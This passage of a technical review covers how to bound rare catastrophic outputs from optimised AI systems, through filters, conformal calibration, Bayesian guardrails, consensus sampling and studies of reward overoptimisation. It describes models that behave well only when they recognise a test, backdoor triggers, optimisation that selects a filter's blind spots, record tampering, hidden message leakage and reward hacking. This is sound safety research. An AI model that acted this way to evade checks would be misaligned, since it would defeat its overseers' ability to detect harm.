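Every method here needs a way to recognise harm. If the check catches a share c of flawed programs, n clean draws bound p at about 3/(cn). If it catches 1% of them, showing that p is below about 10⁻⁶ takes 300 million clean draws. If it catches none, clean draws can't bound p, however many there are.

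False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If a check wrongly flagged one sound program in 10,000, it would put the rate near 10⁻⁴, and only about 1 per cent of the programs it flagged would have real flaws. Importance sampling corrects neither error, because it estimates the same flag rate with fewer samples.

The Alignment Research Center argues that a weak check may still expose a model that deliberately causes harm. Even if the check catches harmful actions only occasionally, a method that measures tiny probabilities could distinguish the model from a harmless one. The argument fails if the check can never catch some harmful actions and the model knows which ones.

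### When the model recognises the test

A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, but mistake one test in ten million for real use and plant the flaw. The developers would then measure p = 10⁻⁷, even though the model could plant the flaw every time in real use.

If a model misbehaves less often in tests than in deployment, sampling from an unsafe version of it does not solve the problem. The unsafe version may write the flaw readily, but the importance weights use the original model's probabilities, which are tiny under test conditions. The method would correctly estimate how often the original model misbehaves in tests, but that estimate would be too low for deployment.

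The Center argues that a harmless model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so even a rate of 10⁻⁷ would be a warning. This works less well for the record-wiping flaw, because a harmless model already produces it by accident at a rate of 10⁻⁶, and deliberate cases would be hard to distinguish from these. Wu and Hilton therefore say that catastrophe must be defined strictly enough that a model could not meet the definition by accident.

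They also suggest estimating the risk over a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could meet in use. The probabilities then become extremely small, such as about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰ for a particular input of 200 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. An estimator would have to distinguish that from zero, which no sampling method could do unless it sampled that input. A narrower distribution is easier to work with but might leave out the input that causes the harmful output. The Center's example is a model that produces the harmful output only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which the model predicts someone will eventually solve. Testers who cannot solve the puzzle cannot write that input, so their estimate would have to use the information the model contains about its trigger.

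## Filters, calibrated thresholds and refusing to answer

Developers can also add a check that looks for harm directly, and withhold any output that fails it. Suppose a filter misses a share β of harmful programs and passes a share a of all programs. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) A random program is both harmful and able to pass with probability βp, so the risk among released programs is

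βp/a.

If the filter misses 1 per cent of flawed programs and passes 75 per cent of all programs, the risk falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, close to the owners' target of 10⁻⁸ per use. The system draws again whenever the filter blocks a program, so it needs only a third more draws.

### What selection does to a filter

The miss rate β is an average over all the flawed programs the base model writes. Selection changes which of these programs reach the filter, and the miss rate among those that do can be as high as 100 per cent.

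Suppose the 1 per cent of flawed programs that the filter misses get the highest scores, while the other 99 per cent score badly. Best-of-1,000 then selects a flawed program about once in 100,000 requests, and the filter passes it every time. If the filter passes three quarters of all selected programs, the probability that a released program is flawed is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Developers who applied the original miss rate β, 1 per cent, to the selected programs would estimate 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too low.

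The system could instead filter first and apply best-of-N to the programs that pass. The density-ratio bound then gives a risk of at most N·βp/a. In the worst case, the filter makes the search 75 times safer, but drawing 75 times as many programs per request brings the risk back to about 0.001.

Training against the filter can be worse, because the density ratio may have no upper bound. Writing only flawed programs takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, and writing only flawed programs that the filter misses takes 18.4. The filter adds only 4.6 nats to the divergence an optimiser needs to make disaster certain. If the reward includes the filter's output, every flawed program that the filter misses also receives the full safety score.

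### Redwood's filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a filter that would stay reliable under this kind of search. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injury in fiction as a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the system failed if the filter let through a sentence in which a character was injured.

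The researchers trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote examples describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Other contractors attacked the classifier with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round of attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples.

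The final filter blocked any sentence that it estimated had more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of describing an injury. Even at this strict threshold, human judges liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious test examples | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless examples blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
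| Average time for a contractor to find a miss by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The test examples came from 100,033 random snippets, so the researchers had to label about 50,000 snippets for each miss. The formula βp/a gives a rate of about one injurious snippet in every 37,000 released. A contractor with the tool could still find a miss in less than half an hour.

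Adversarial training made attacks take about twice as long but did not measurably change the random miss rate. With only two or three misses per classifier, the test could hardly have detected a change. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died earlier, but the researchers used the same tool to find cases of direct injury. Redwood later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a filter with no failures that anyone could find.

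Some of the obstacles are smaller now. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and many of its mistakes came from misunderstanding the story, which a current language model would do less often. Ziegler and colleagues also asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates and suggested techniques like adaptive multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu applied to language models in 2026. But Ziegler and colleagues expected the problem to remain qualitatively the same with larger classifiers. A search can still look for whatever mistakes a better classifier makes.

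### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for how strict a filter that makes mistakes must be to keep the average harm below a target. The rule works for a filter of any quality.

The developers need a calibration set, which is a set of n examples with known outcomes that they did not use to train the filter. For each example and each possible threshold, they record a loss, such as 1 if the system would release a flawed program and 0 otherwise. The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and it must have a known maximum B. The developers then choose the loosest threshold at which

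(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target risk. The extra B stands for the next program, whose loss nobody knows yet, so the rule assumes the worst.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the next program to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. If they are exchangeable, the next program is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals their average loss. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

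The proof compares the developers' threshold with one chosen by someone who knows all n + 1 losses. That threshold keeps the average loss at or below α, so the next program's expected loss under it is also at most α. The developers' threshold is at least as strict, because they assumed the worst about the missing loss, and a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss.

With 999 calibration programs and a target of 1 per cent, the rule allows at most nine flawed programs to pass. In ordinary applications, the rule is only slightly stricter than the target requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a system that marks polyps in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10 per cent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed an average of 9.87 per cent.

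Bounding the probability of a rare disaster takes far more data. With B = 1, the extra term alone is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 10⁻⁶ takes at least 999,999 calibration programs. At that minimum, none of them may be both flawed and released. With fewer programs, the rule refuses every request. The owners' target of 10⁻⁸ takes about 100 million programs. At the base rate, about 100 of these would be flawed, and the filter would have to block them all.

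This is a third of the 300 million clean draws needed to show the same limit with 95 per cent confidence, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration data as well as the next case. Developers with an unlucky calibration set may therefore choose a threshold whose true risk is well above α.

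### When a stricter filter lets the flaw through

Selecting outputs after calibration breaks exchangeability, because the output that wins a search is not a typical draw. The developers could calibrate on winning outputs instead, but each calibration example would then take 1,000 draws, and they would have to recalibrate from scratch whenever the score or N changed.

Even then, the loss may rise as the filter gets stricter. Suppose a pool contains two programs. The sound one scores 9 and has a suspicion rating of 0.3, while the flawed one scores 8 and has a rating of 0.2. If the filter blocks ratings above 0.4, both programs pass and the system releases the sound one because it scores higher. If the filter blocks ratings above 0.25, only the flawed program passes, so the system releases it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition on losses, the expected loss can come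 arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) points out that the original proof has two separable steps, first that losses that never rise make the choice of threshold stable, and second that stability is enough for a guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea in a rule that starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it until the adjusted average loss first exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most α plus an allowance, which is larger when losses change more sharply with the threshold and when replacing one calibration example would move the chosen threshold further.

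One test of this rule used medical answers from GPT-3.5. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise when the filter removes a true claim. The rule held the average false share at or below every target tested, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

### Limiting the worst tenth

An average can hide a few very bad answers among many good ones. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm among the worst share of cases. If nine answers in ten have a toxicity of 0.05 and the tenth has 0.8, the overall average is 0.125, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.8.

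People's ratings define harm in this method, but a cheap machine score does the filtering. Calibration works as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw a set of candidate answers and have people rate them all.
2. For each threshold, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
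4. Choose the loosest threshold at which this upper estimate, there and at every stricter threshold, is at most α.

Loosening the threshold can only add candidates, so the worst harm rating among those that pass never falls. Recording the worst rating also protects against selection, because the threshold was calibrated as if the system returned the most harmful passing candidate. The system may therefore return whichever passing candidate has the highest proxy reward. This covers searches over candidate sets built in the same way, but not over much larger ones.

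In use, the rule that takes the least computation is to draw answers until one has a machine score below the threshold. If an answer passes with probability π, this takes 1/π draws on average. Over many prompts, the average number of draws is the average of 1/π, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of it. If half the answers pass on nine prompts in ten, but only 1 per cent pass on the tenth, the average is 11.8 draws. Under the guarantee, the system may decline to answer when no candidate in the set passes.

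Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60 per cent of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and copies of it retrained on biased data to produce the machine scores. The rank correlations between the machine scores and the stand-in human scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

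The method kept the CVaR of the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases at or below targets between 0.15 and 0.35. It needed fewer draws than two more conservative ways of computing the margin, and the number fell further as the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones. The paper's introduction claims finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem for its main method holds only in the limit of many prompts. The two more conservative versions have finite-sample guarantees.

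CVaR does not solve the problem of rare disasters. Suppose raters give flawed programs a 1 and sound ones a 0, and each program has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of being flawed. If the developers calibrate on 6,000 prompts with 32 programs each, there is an 83 per cent chance that the data contain no flawed program. The estimated CVaR and its margin would then be zero, and the method would pass everything. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that ratings vary continuously.

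### Calibrating how far a policy may move

Conformal policy control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, puts the adjustable threshold on the policy, so that calibration sets the density-ratio cap. The developers have a safe policy whose average loss they accept and an optimised policy they have not tested. They limit each output's probability under the optimised policy to at most b times its probability under the safe policy, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. As b goes from very small to very large, the result moves from the safe policy to the optimised one. If the limit removes half of the optimised policy's probability, rescaling doubles the rest, so the largest density ratio can reach 2b.

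To choose b, the developers use importance sampling to estimate the new policy's loss from the safe policy's outputs, weighting each known loss by the output's density ratio. The method adds the next, unseen output with the largest possible weight and loss, then raises b from the safe end and stops before the total exceeds α. It does this because estimating the loss for many values of b and taking the largest one that looks safe would favour values whose loss had been underestimated by chance.

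The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, b would change if one calibration example were replaced. If B = 1 and α is tiny, the limit is roughly α + ε, so the choice of b would have to be almost perfectly stable to rule out a rare disaster. The proof also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

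Suppose the owners accepted a risk of 10⁻⁵ and wanted to allow density ratios up to M = 10. The weight on the unseen output is about M/n, so they would need at least a million calibration programs. The bound M·p also allows a ratio of 10 in this case. With enough data, conformal policy control can allow a larger ratio if optimisation favours sound programs over flawed ones in the calibration set.

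In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles protein design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept the rate of violations near the chosen target. Mild limits, with targets above 60 per cent, slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment the target was 20 per cent. These rates are far above one in a million, and the guarantee holds only on average over requests, so it does not protect a customer whose request is unusually risky.

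### Consulting the most pessimistic plausible theory

Calibration relies on new cases resembling old ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action separately. It considers many theories of how the world works, finds the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and blocks the action if the predicted harm exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves two bounds that support the idea.

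Both start with a countable list of theories, each with a prior probability. Observations turn these into posterior probabilities, which measure how plausible each theory is given the data. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

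An agent's own actions change what it observes, so the other bound allows any sequence of data. It uses a caution parameter, κ, between 0 and 1. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and uses a theory only if its posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If κ is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in use is never below the true probability of harm.

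The table applies this rule to a single program. A, B, C and D are theories about what it will do.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With κ = 0.1, the guardrail uses A and B and estimates the risk at 4 × 10⁻⁹. With κ = 0.05, it also uses C, and the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.005, it adds D, and the estimate rises to 0.2. A smaller κ therefore makes the guardrail more cautious. With a large κ, the guardrail can be less cautious than the posterior-weighted average of the predictions, which is 0.002 here.

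Suppose the owners of the coding system accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster over a million uses. They could allot half of that to the chance that the bound ever fails, by setting δ = 0.005. They could then block every program with an estimated risk above 5 × 10⁻⁹, so that the programs they allow add at most another 0.005. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand, κ would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁶. A single theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 could then be enough to block a harmless program.

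Unlike a filter's miss rate, this bound holds for every possible action at once, so an optimiser cannot defeat it by searching for the action with the best score. This advantage depends on computing the posteriors exactly. A neural network that approximates them would have errors of its own, and an agent could find loopholes in the risk estimator just as it could select a filter's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open problem.

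The guardrail was tested in a setting where exact calculation was possible. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a limit. When κ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When κ was close to 0, it blocked nearly every action, which kept both explosions and reward low. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large κ usually led the guardrail to underestimate that probability.

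Tampering with the evidence is another danger. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another only when somebody records it. The data cannot distinguish the two while the records are accurate, but with a small enough κ, the guardrail is likely to keep using both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power could make estimates of the probability of harm more accurate, so safety might improve as AI systems grow. He leaves open how to keep the guardrail from greatly overestimating harm and how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something a system can calculate.

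### Asking several models and refusing when they disagree

Some flaws may be impossible to recognise from the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no efficient inspection can find certain hidden messages and vulnerabilities. Its method compares how likely several models are to produce an output, rather than inspecting the output itself.

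The developers need k models, of which they believe at least s are safe, although they need not know which. For each request, the system runs up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that output under all k models.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
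4. If the output is not accepted, start another round. After R failed rounds, refuse to answer.

Suppose two of three coding models are safe and the third plants a flaw in every program. A sound program might have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 under the safe models and zero under the third. The two smallest probabilities average 0.0005 and all three average 0.001, so the system accepts the program half the time. A flawed program might have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under each safe model and 0.003 under the third. The system accepts it about one time in a million.

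In each round, the probability of returning an output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which cannot exceed its average probability under the safe models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of harm. This density-ratio cap of R relative to the safe models holds even if the remaining models are adversarial. None of the earlier caps protects against a base model that plants flaws.

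The system refuses less often when the models agree more. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give each output. The system refuses with probability (1 − Z)^R. If most of the models are safe, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output.

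The table assumes three models, two of them safe with an average risk of 10⁻⁶ and an overlap of 0.2, so Z is at least 0.1. The last column uses this minimum to tighten the bound, because the system's risk cannot exceed the safe models' average risk divided by Z, however many rounds it runs.

| Rounds R | Highest refusal rate | Risk bound from R alone | Risk bound using Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
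| 10 | 35% | 0.00001 | 0.0000065 |
| 22 | 10% | 0.000022 | 0.000009 |
| 44 | 1% | 0.000044 | 0.00001 |

An overlap of 0.2 is realistic for short answers such as yes or no. For long texts, Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap very little, because each spreads its probability over different wordings. If every pair of the three models overlapped by one in a million, the system would need more than 460,000 rounds to answer half of all requests, and the risk bound from R alone would be at least 0.46.

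The method also limits how much information an unsafe model can secretly pass on. Such a model can affect only which of R draws from the safe models the system returns, or whether the system refuses. It can therefore leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or 4 bits for R = 15, but the leaks add up over many requests.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, in a test they call a sanity check. Two sources produced ordinary images from the same model, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random returns a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It refused 37 per cent of the prompts with one round and none with four. However, no failures in 30 prompts does not rule out a failure rate of 12 per cent, and the two safe sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model.

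The assumption that s models are safe is hardest to defend when models fail together. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in one of three models gains little, because the other two still behave safely when the trigger appears. But some jailbreaks work on many models, and models trained on similar code may make the same accidental mistake. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records how often the system accepts each model's outputs and excludes models it identifies as unsafe. These records would do little to identify a model that plants a flaw only once in a million requests.

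Selecting among answers after consensus sampling multiplies the bound on risk again. With Z = 0.1 and safe models with a risk of 10⁻⁶, each answer has a risk of at most 10⁻⁵. If the owners collected 1,000 such answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward, the bound would rise to 0.01.

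## What a lower risk costs in performance

A cap on the density ratio limits how hard developers can search, so they lose some of the quality a longer search would find. If scores are normally distributed, this loss is small compared with the reduction in the risk bound. The table gives the average score of the best of N programs, in standard deviations above the mean, and the bound N·p for p = 10⁻⁶.

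| Draws per request, N | Average best score | Bound on the risk | Gain over the previous row | Harm at which the extra draws stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.00001 | 1.5 (over a single draw) | about 170,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | about 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.7 | about 800 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | about 70 |

From 10 draws to 10,000, the average score rises by a factor of 2.5 and the risk bound by a factor of 1,000. The last column is the gain in score divided by the increase in the bound. If the loss from a disaster, in standard deviations of score, is greater than this number, the extra draws do more harm than good in the worst case. For example, if the owners of the coding system count wiped records as a loss of 5,000 standard deviations, they should go from 10 draws to 100, but not from 100 to 1,000.

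A better selection method would hardly change these figures. No policy with the same cap scores higher than a quantilizer, which averages only 3.4 at a cap of 1,000.

### When less search is a good bargain

Mild optimisation makes sense when a flawed output would do great harm and might be among the top-scoring outputs. If the flaw is independent of the score, the risk stays at p for any N, so developers with good evidence of independence only lose quality by searching less.

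The trade-off also depends on how valuable the best outputs are. In some work, such as the search for inventions, a few results are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the score measures value correctly, every output is worth at least 1, and the chance that an output is worth more than x is x⁻². The best of 10 outputs is then worth about 5.7 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 177. In this case, going from 10 outputs to 10,000 raises the risk bound a thousandfold and the average value of the best output about 31-fold.

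Mild optimisation is least attractive when the task is all or nothing. Suppose one program in 10,000 solves a customer's problem and the others are worthless. Best-of-10,000 finds a solution for 63 per cent of requests, while best-of-10 finds one for only 0.1 per cent. The smaller search cuts the risk bound by a factor of 1,000 but loses nearly all the solutions. The risk bound per problem solved is about 0.01 with 10 draws and 0.016 with 10,000.

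### A useful solution and its harmful twin

Let g be the base rate of useful outputs with the top score, and let p now be the base rate of harmful outputs that look the same. An output sampled from the top is harmful with probability

p/(p + g).

Suppose one program in a billion solves a hard problem, so g = 10⁻⁹, and harmful programs that appear to solve it are a thousand times rarer, so p = 10⁻¹². The system needs about a billion draws to find a program with the top score, and the probability that this program is harmful is about one in a thousand. If useful solutions are as rare as harmful ones, so that g = p, that probability is one half, however small p is.

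Searching less does not improve the ratio of harmful programs to useful ones. With g = 10⁻⁹ and p = 10⁻¹², a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ returns a harmful program once in a million requests and a useful one once in a thousand, which is still one harmful program for every thousand useful ones.

A different selection rule cannot help either if it uses only the score and the base distribution. Suppose program A solves the problem, program B wipes the records, and both have the same score and base probability. If their effects were swapped, the rule's inputs would be the same, so it would return A and B as often as before. A rule that favours A is therefore safer than a coin toss in the original case and more dangerous by the same amount in the swapped one. Averaged over both cases, it returns the harmful program as often as the useful one. Refusing to answer makes both rarer without changing the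 ratio. No such rule can therefore make a solution safe when a harmful program has the same score and is equally rare.

Developers have to use other information or change the base distribution. With g = p, a filter that blocks 99 per cent of the harmful programs and none of the useful ones would cut the risk from one half to about 1 per cent, but would nearly double the number of draws. A better base model could help more. If it solved the problem once in a thousand draws and p stayed at 10⁻¹², the risk would be about 10⁻⁹, which meets the owners' target of 10⁻⁸. But a model that writes more solutions may also write more of their harmful counterparts.

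### Coverage and pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a general limit that depends on how rare good outputs are. It measures the coverage of a good policy, C, by the policy's own average density ratio relative to the base distribution. A policy that returns only useful programs, in their base proportions, has C = 1/g. Let ε² be the proxy reward's average squared error under the base distribution. For some tasks with this coverage and error, every method that works by sampling and scoring the base model's outputs falls short of the good policy's average true reward by at least

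¼·√(C·ε²).

If a reward model scores every output correctly except the harmful twins, which it scores 1 instead of 0, then ε² = p. The shortfall is then ¼·√(p/g), which is a quarter of the reward range when g = p.

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit because increasing N has two opposing effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is guaranteed to be at most C/N + ε·√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. Drawing more outputs makes the pool more likely to contain a good one, which reduces C/N, but it also exposes more of the reward model's errors, which increases ε·√N.

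The paper instead proposes a pessimistic sampler that separates the two effects. It imitates training with a chi-squared penalty by weighting each output by how far its score exceeds a threshold. If R is the highest possible score and β is the strength of the penalty, no density ratio exceeds about R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the cap is about 100 however many outputs the system draws, and the risk of the record-wiping flaw stays below about 0.0001. With a well-chosen β, the sampler's guarantee matches the lower limit apart from constants.

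The researchers tested both methods on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They sampled 20,000 answers per question and allowed each method up to 8,192 draws. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic sampler by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers tuned β but not N, which favours the pessimistic sampler.

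### Where more search begins to hurt

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies.

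In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward under best-of-N closely followed d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Under this formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the true reward peaks at best-of-19, with a divergence of about 2 nats, then best-of-8,000, at about 8 nats, is no better than a single draw.

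For reinforcement learning, the formula was d·(a − b·ln d). Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the pressure from different methods. At equal proxy reward, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

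*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in this proxy.

More preference data can delay the peak. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the largest possible gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If true rewards are independent and normal, the largest average gain grows with the square root of the KL budget, as it did for normal errors. For best-of-1,000, which has a KL budget of 5.9 nats, it is about 3.4 standard deviations. The amount of data also limits the gain, and this limit grows with the square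 root of log M.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve in log M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M.

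Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log M, where M is the amount of data. For best-of-N, this means taking roughly ten times as many draws when there is ten times as much data. The bound N·p then also rises tenfold, while quality improves slightly. They don't account for rare disasters in the recommended budget, because their model of independent normal rewards has none.

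### What the top scores reveal

Developers could look for the decline directly by checking the true quality of the outputs that a search is likely to select. Gui and colleagues estimate how good the top-scoring outputs are and limit N if those outputs are worse than the pool as a whole. They tested this with each of 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per question.

The rare failures in code generation accounted for six of these combinations. With one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, any search was worse than a random choice, and best-of-32 lowered the share by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three was a 340-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, so a large reward model is not necessarily safe to search against.

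The researchers chose limits on N using half the data and tested them on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the limits improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Applying a softer selection rule to every combination worked about as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the new measure at predicting where a limit would help.

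However, good ranking accuracy does not rule out failure. In simulations with normally distributed errors that were larger for worse outputs, best-of-512 could do worse than choosing at random. In one failing case, ranking accuracy was still about 83 per cent.

The method can detect only problems common enough to affect the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of the top fraction δ of outputs changes the average result of best-of-N by at most N·δ times the reward range. For a flaw in the top millionth of scores, the change at N = 32 is at most 0.000032 of the range. They therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

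### Reinforcement learning against best-of-N

Best-of-N always samples from the same model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model after each round, so an exploit that was rare at first can become common and lead to others. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compared the two as ways of finding loopholes in rules.

Researchers built 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes a plan and a second model works out the consequences and scores it. Thirty-two of the settings come from real regulations with known loopholes that authorities or companies later closed. In one, travellers can save money by booking a flight beyond their destination and leaving at the stopover. The researchers asked the first model for a high score but did not ask it to find loopholes. After each round of reinforcement learning, they added a rule against every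 exploit that had worked.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same total number of plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Same loopholes in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
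| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations. Repeated prompting also used the growing list of rules but did much worse, which suggests that training the model mattered. In the fictional worlds, best-of-N did better than reinforcement learning with the same number of samples, and reinforcement learning did only slightly better than repeated prompting.

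Liu and colleagues also tried to restrain the training in three of the real settings, where the model otherwise found 70 per cent of the known loopholes on average. Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point changed this figure only slightly. Making the model's sampling less random worked best, reducing the figure to 57 per cent. In a separate test across all 32 real settings, penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but had little effect on the total found.

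Three settings are too few to show that KL penalties don't work in general. The measure counts a loophole as found if it appears in even one plan. A penalty could therefore make an exploit ten times rarer without changing the result, so the experiment provides little evidence about the probability of a harmful output per use. The experiment also relies on a simulator for consequences and on another language model to judge which loopholes match, though that model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases.

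### Aiming for a target

Another way to reduce the pressure is to give the agent a target instead of asking for the highest score. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise, asks the agent to make its average result equal to the target. Satisficing, by contrast, only requires a result at least as good as the target, so the agent may still maximise.

In an example adapted from the project, an agent must bring home two apples on average, but the market sells them in packs of three. The agent always arrives before closing time if it walks, but only with probability two thirds if it takes public transport. If it takes public transport and buys one pack, it brings home two apples on average. It gets the same average if it walks and buys one pack with probability two thirds, and stays at home otherwise.

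An agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions can hit any target between the lowest and highest averages its policies can achieve. At each step, SatisfIA's algorithm chooses one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it. It randomises between them so that the average matches the current target, then sets a new target for the resulting situation. Since many policies can hit the same target, designers can choose among them for safety, for example by preferring actions that change little.

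An agent can achieve a target average and still take extreme actions. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial average. It could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The algorithm therefore needs further rules for choosing which two actions to randomise between, and much of its safety depends on those rules.

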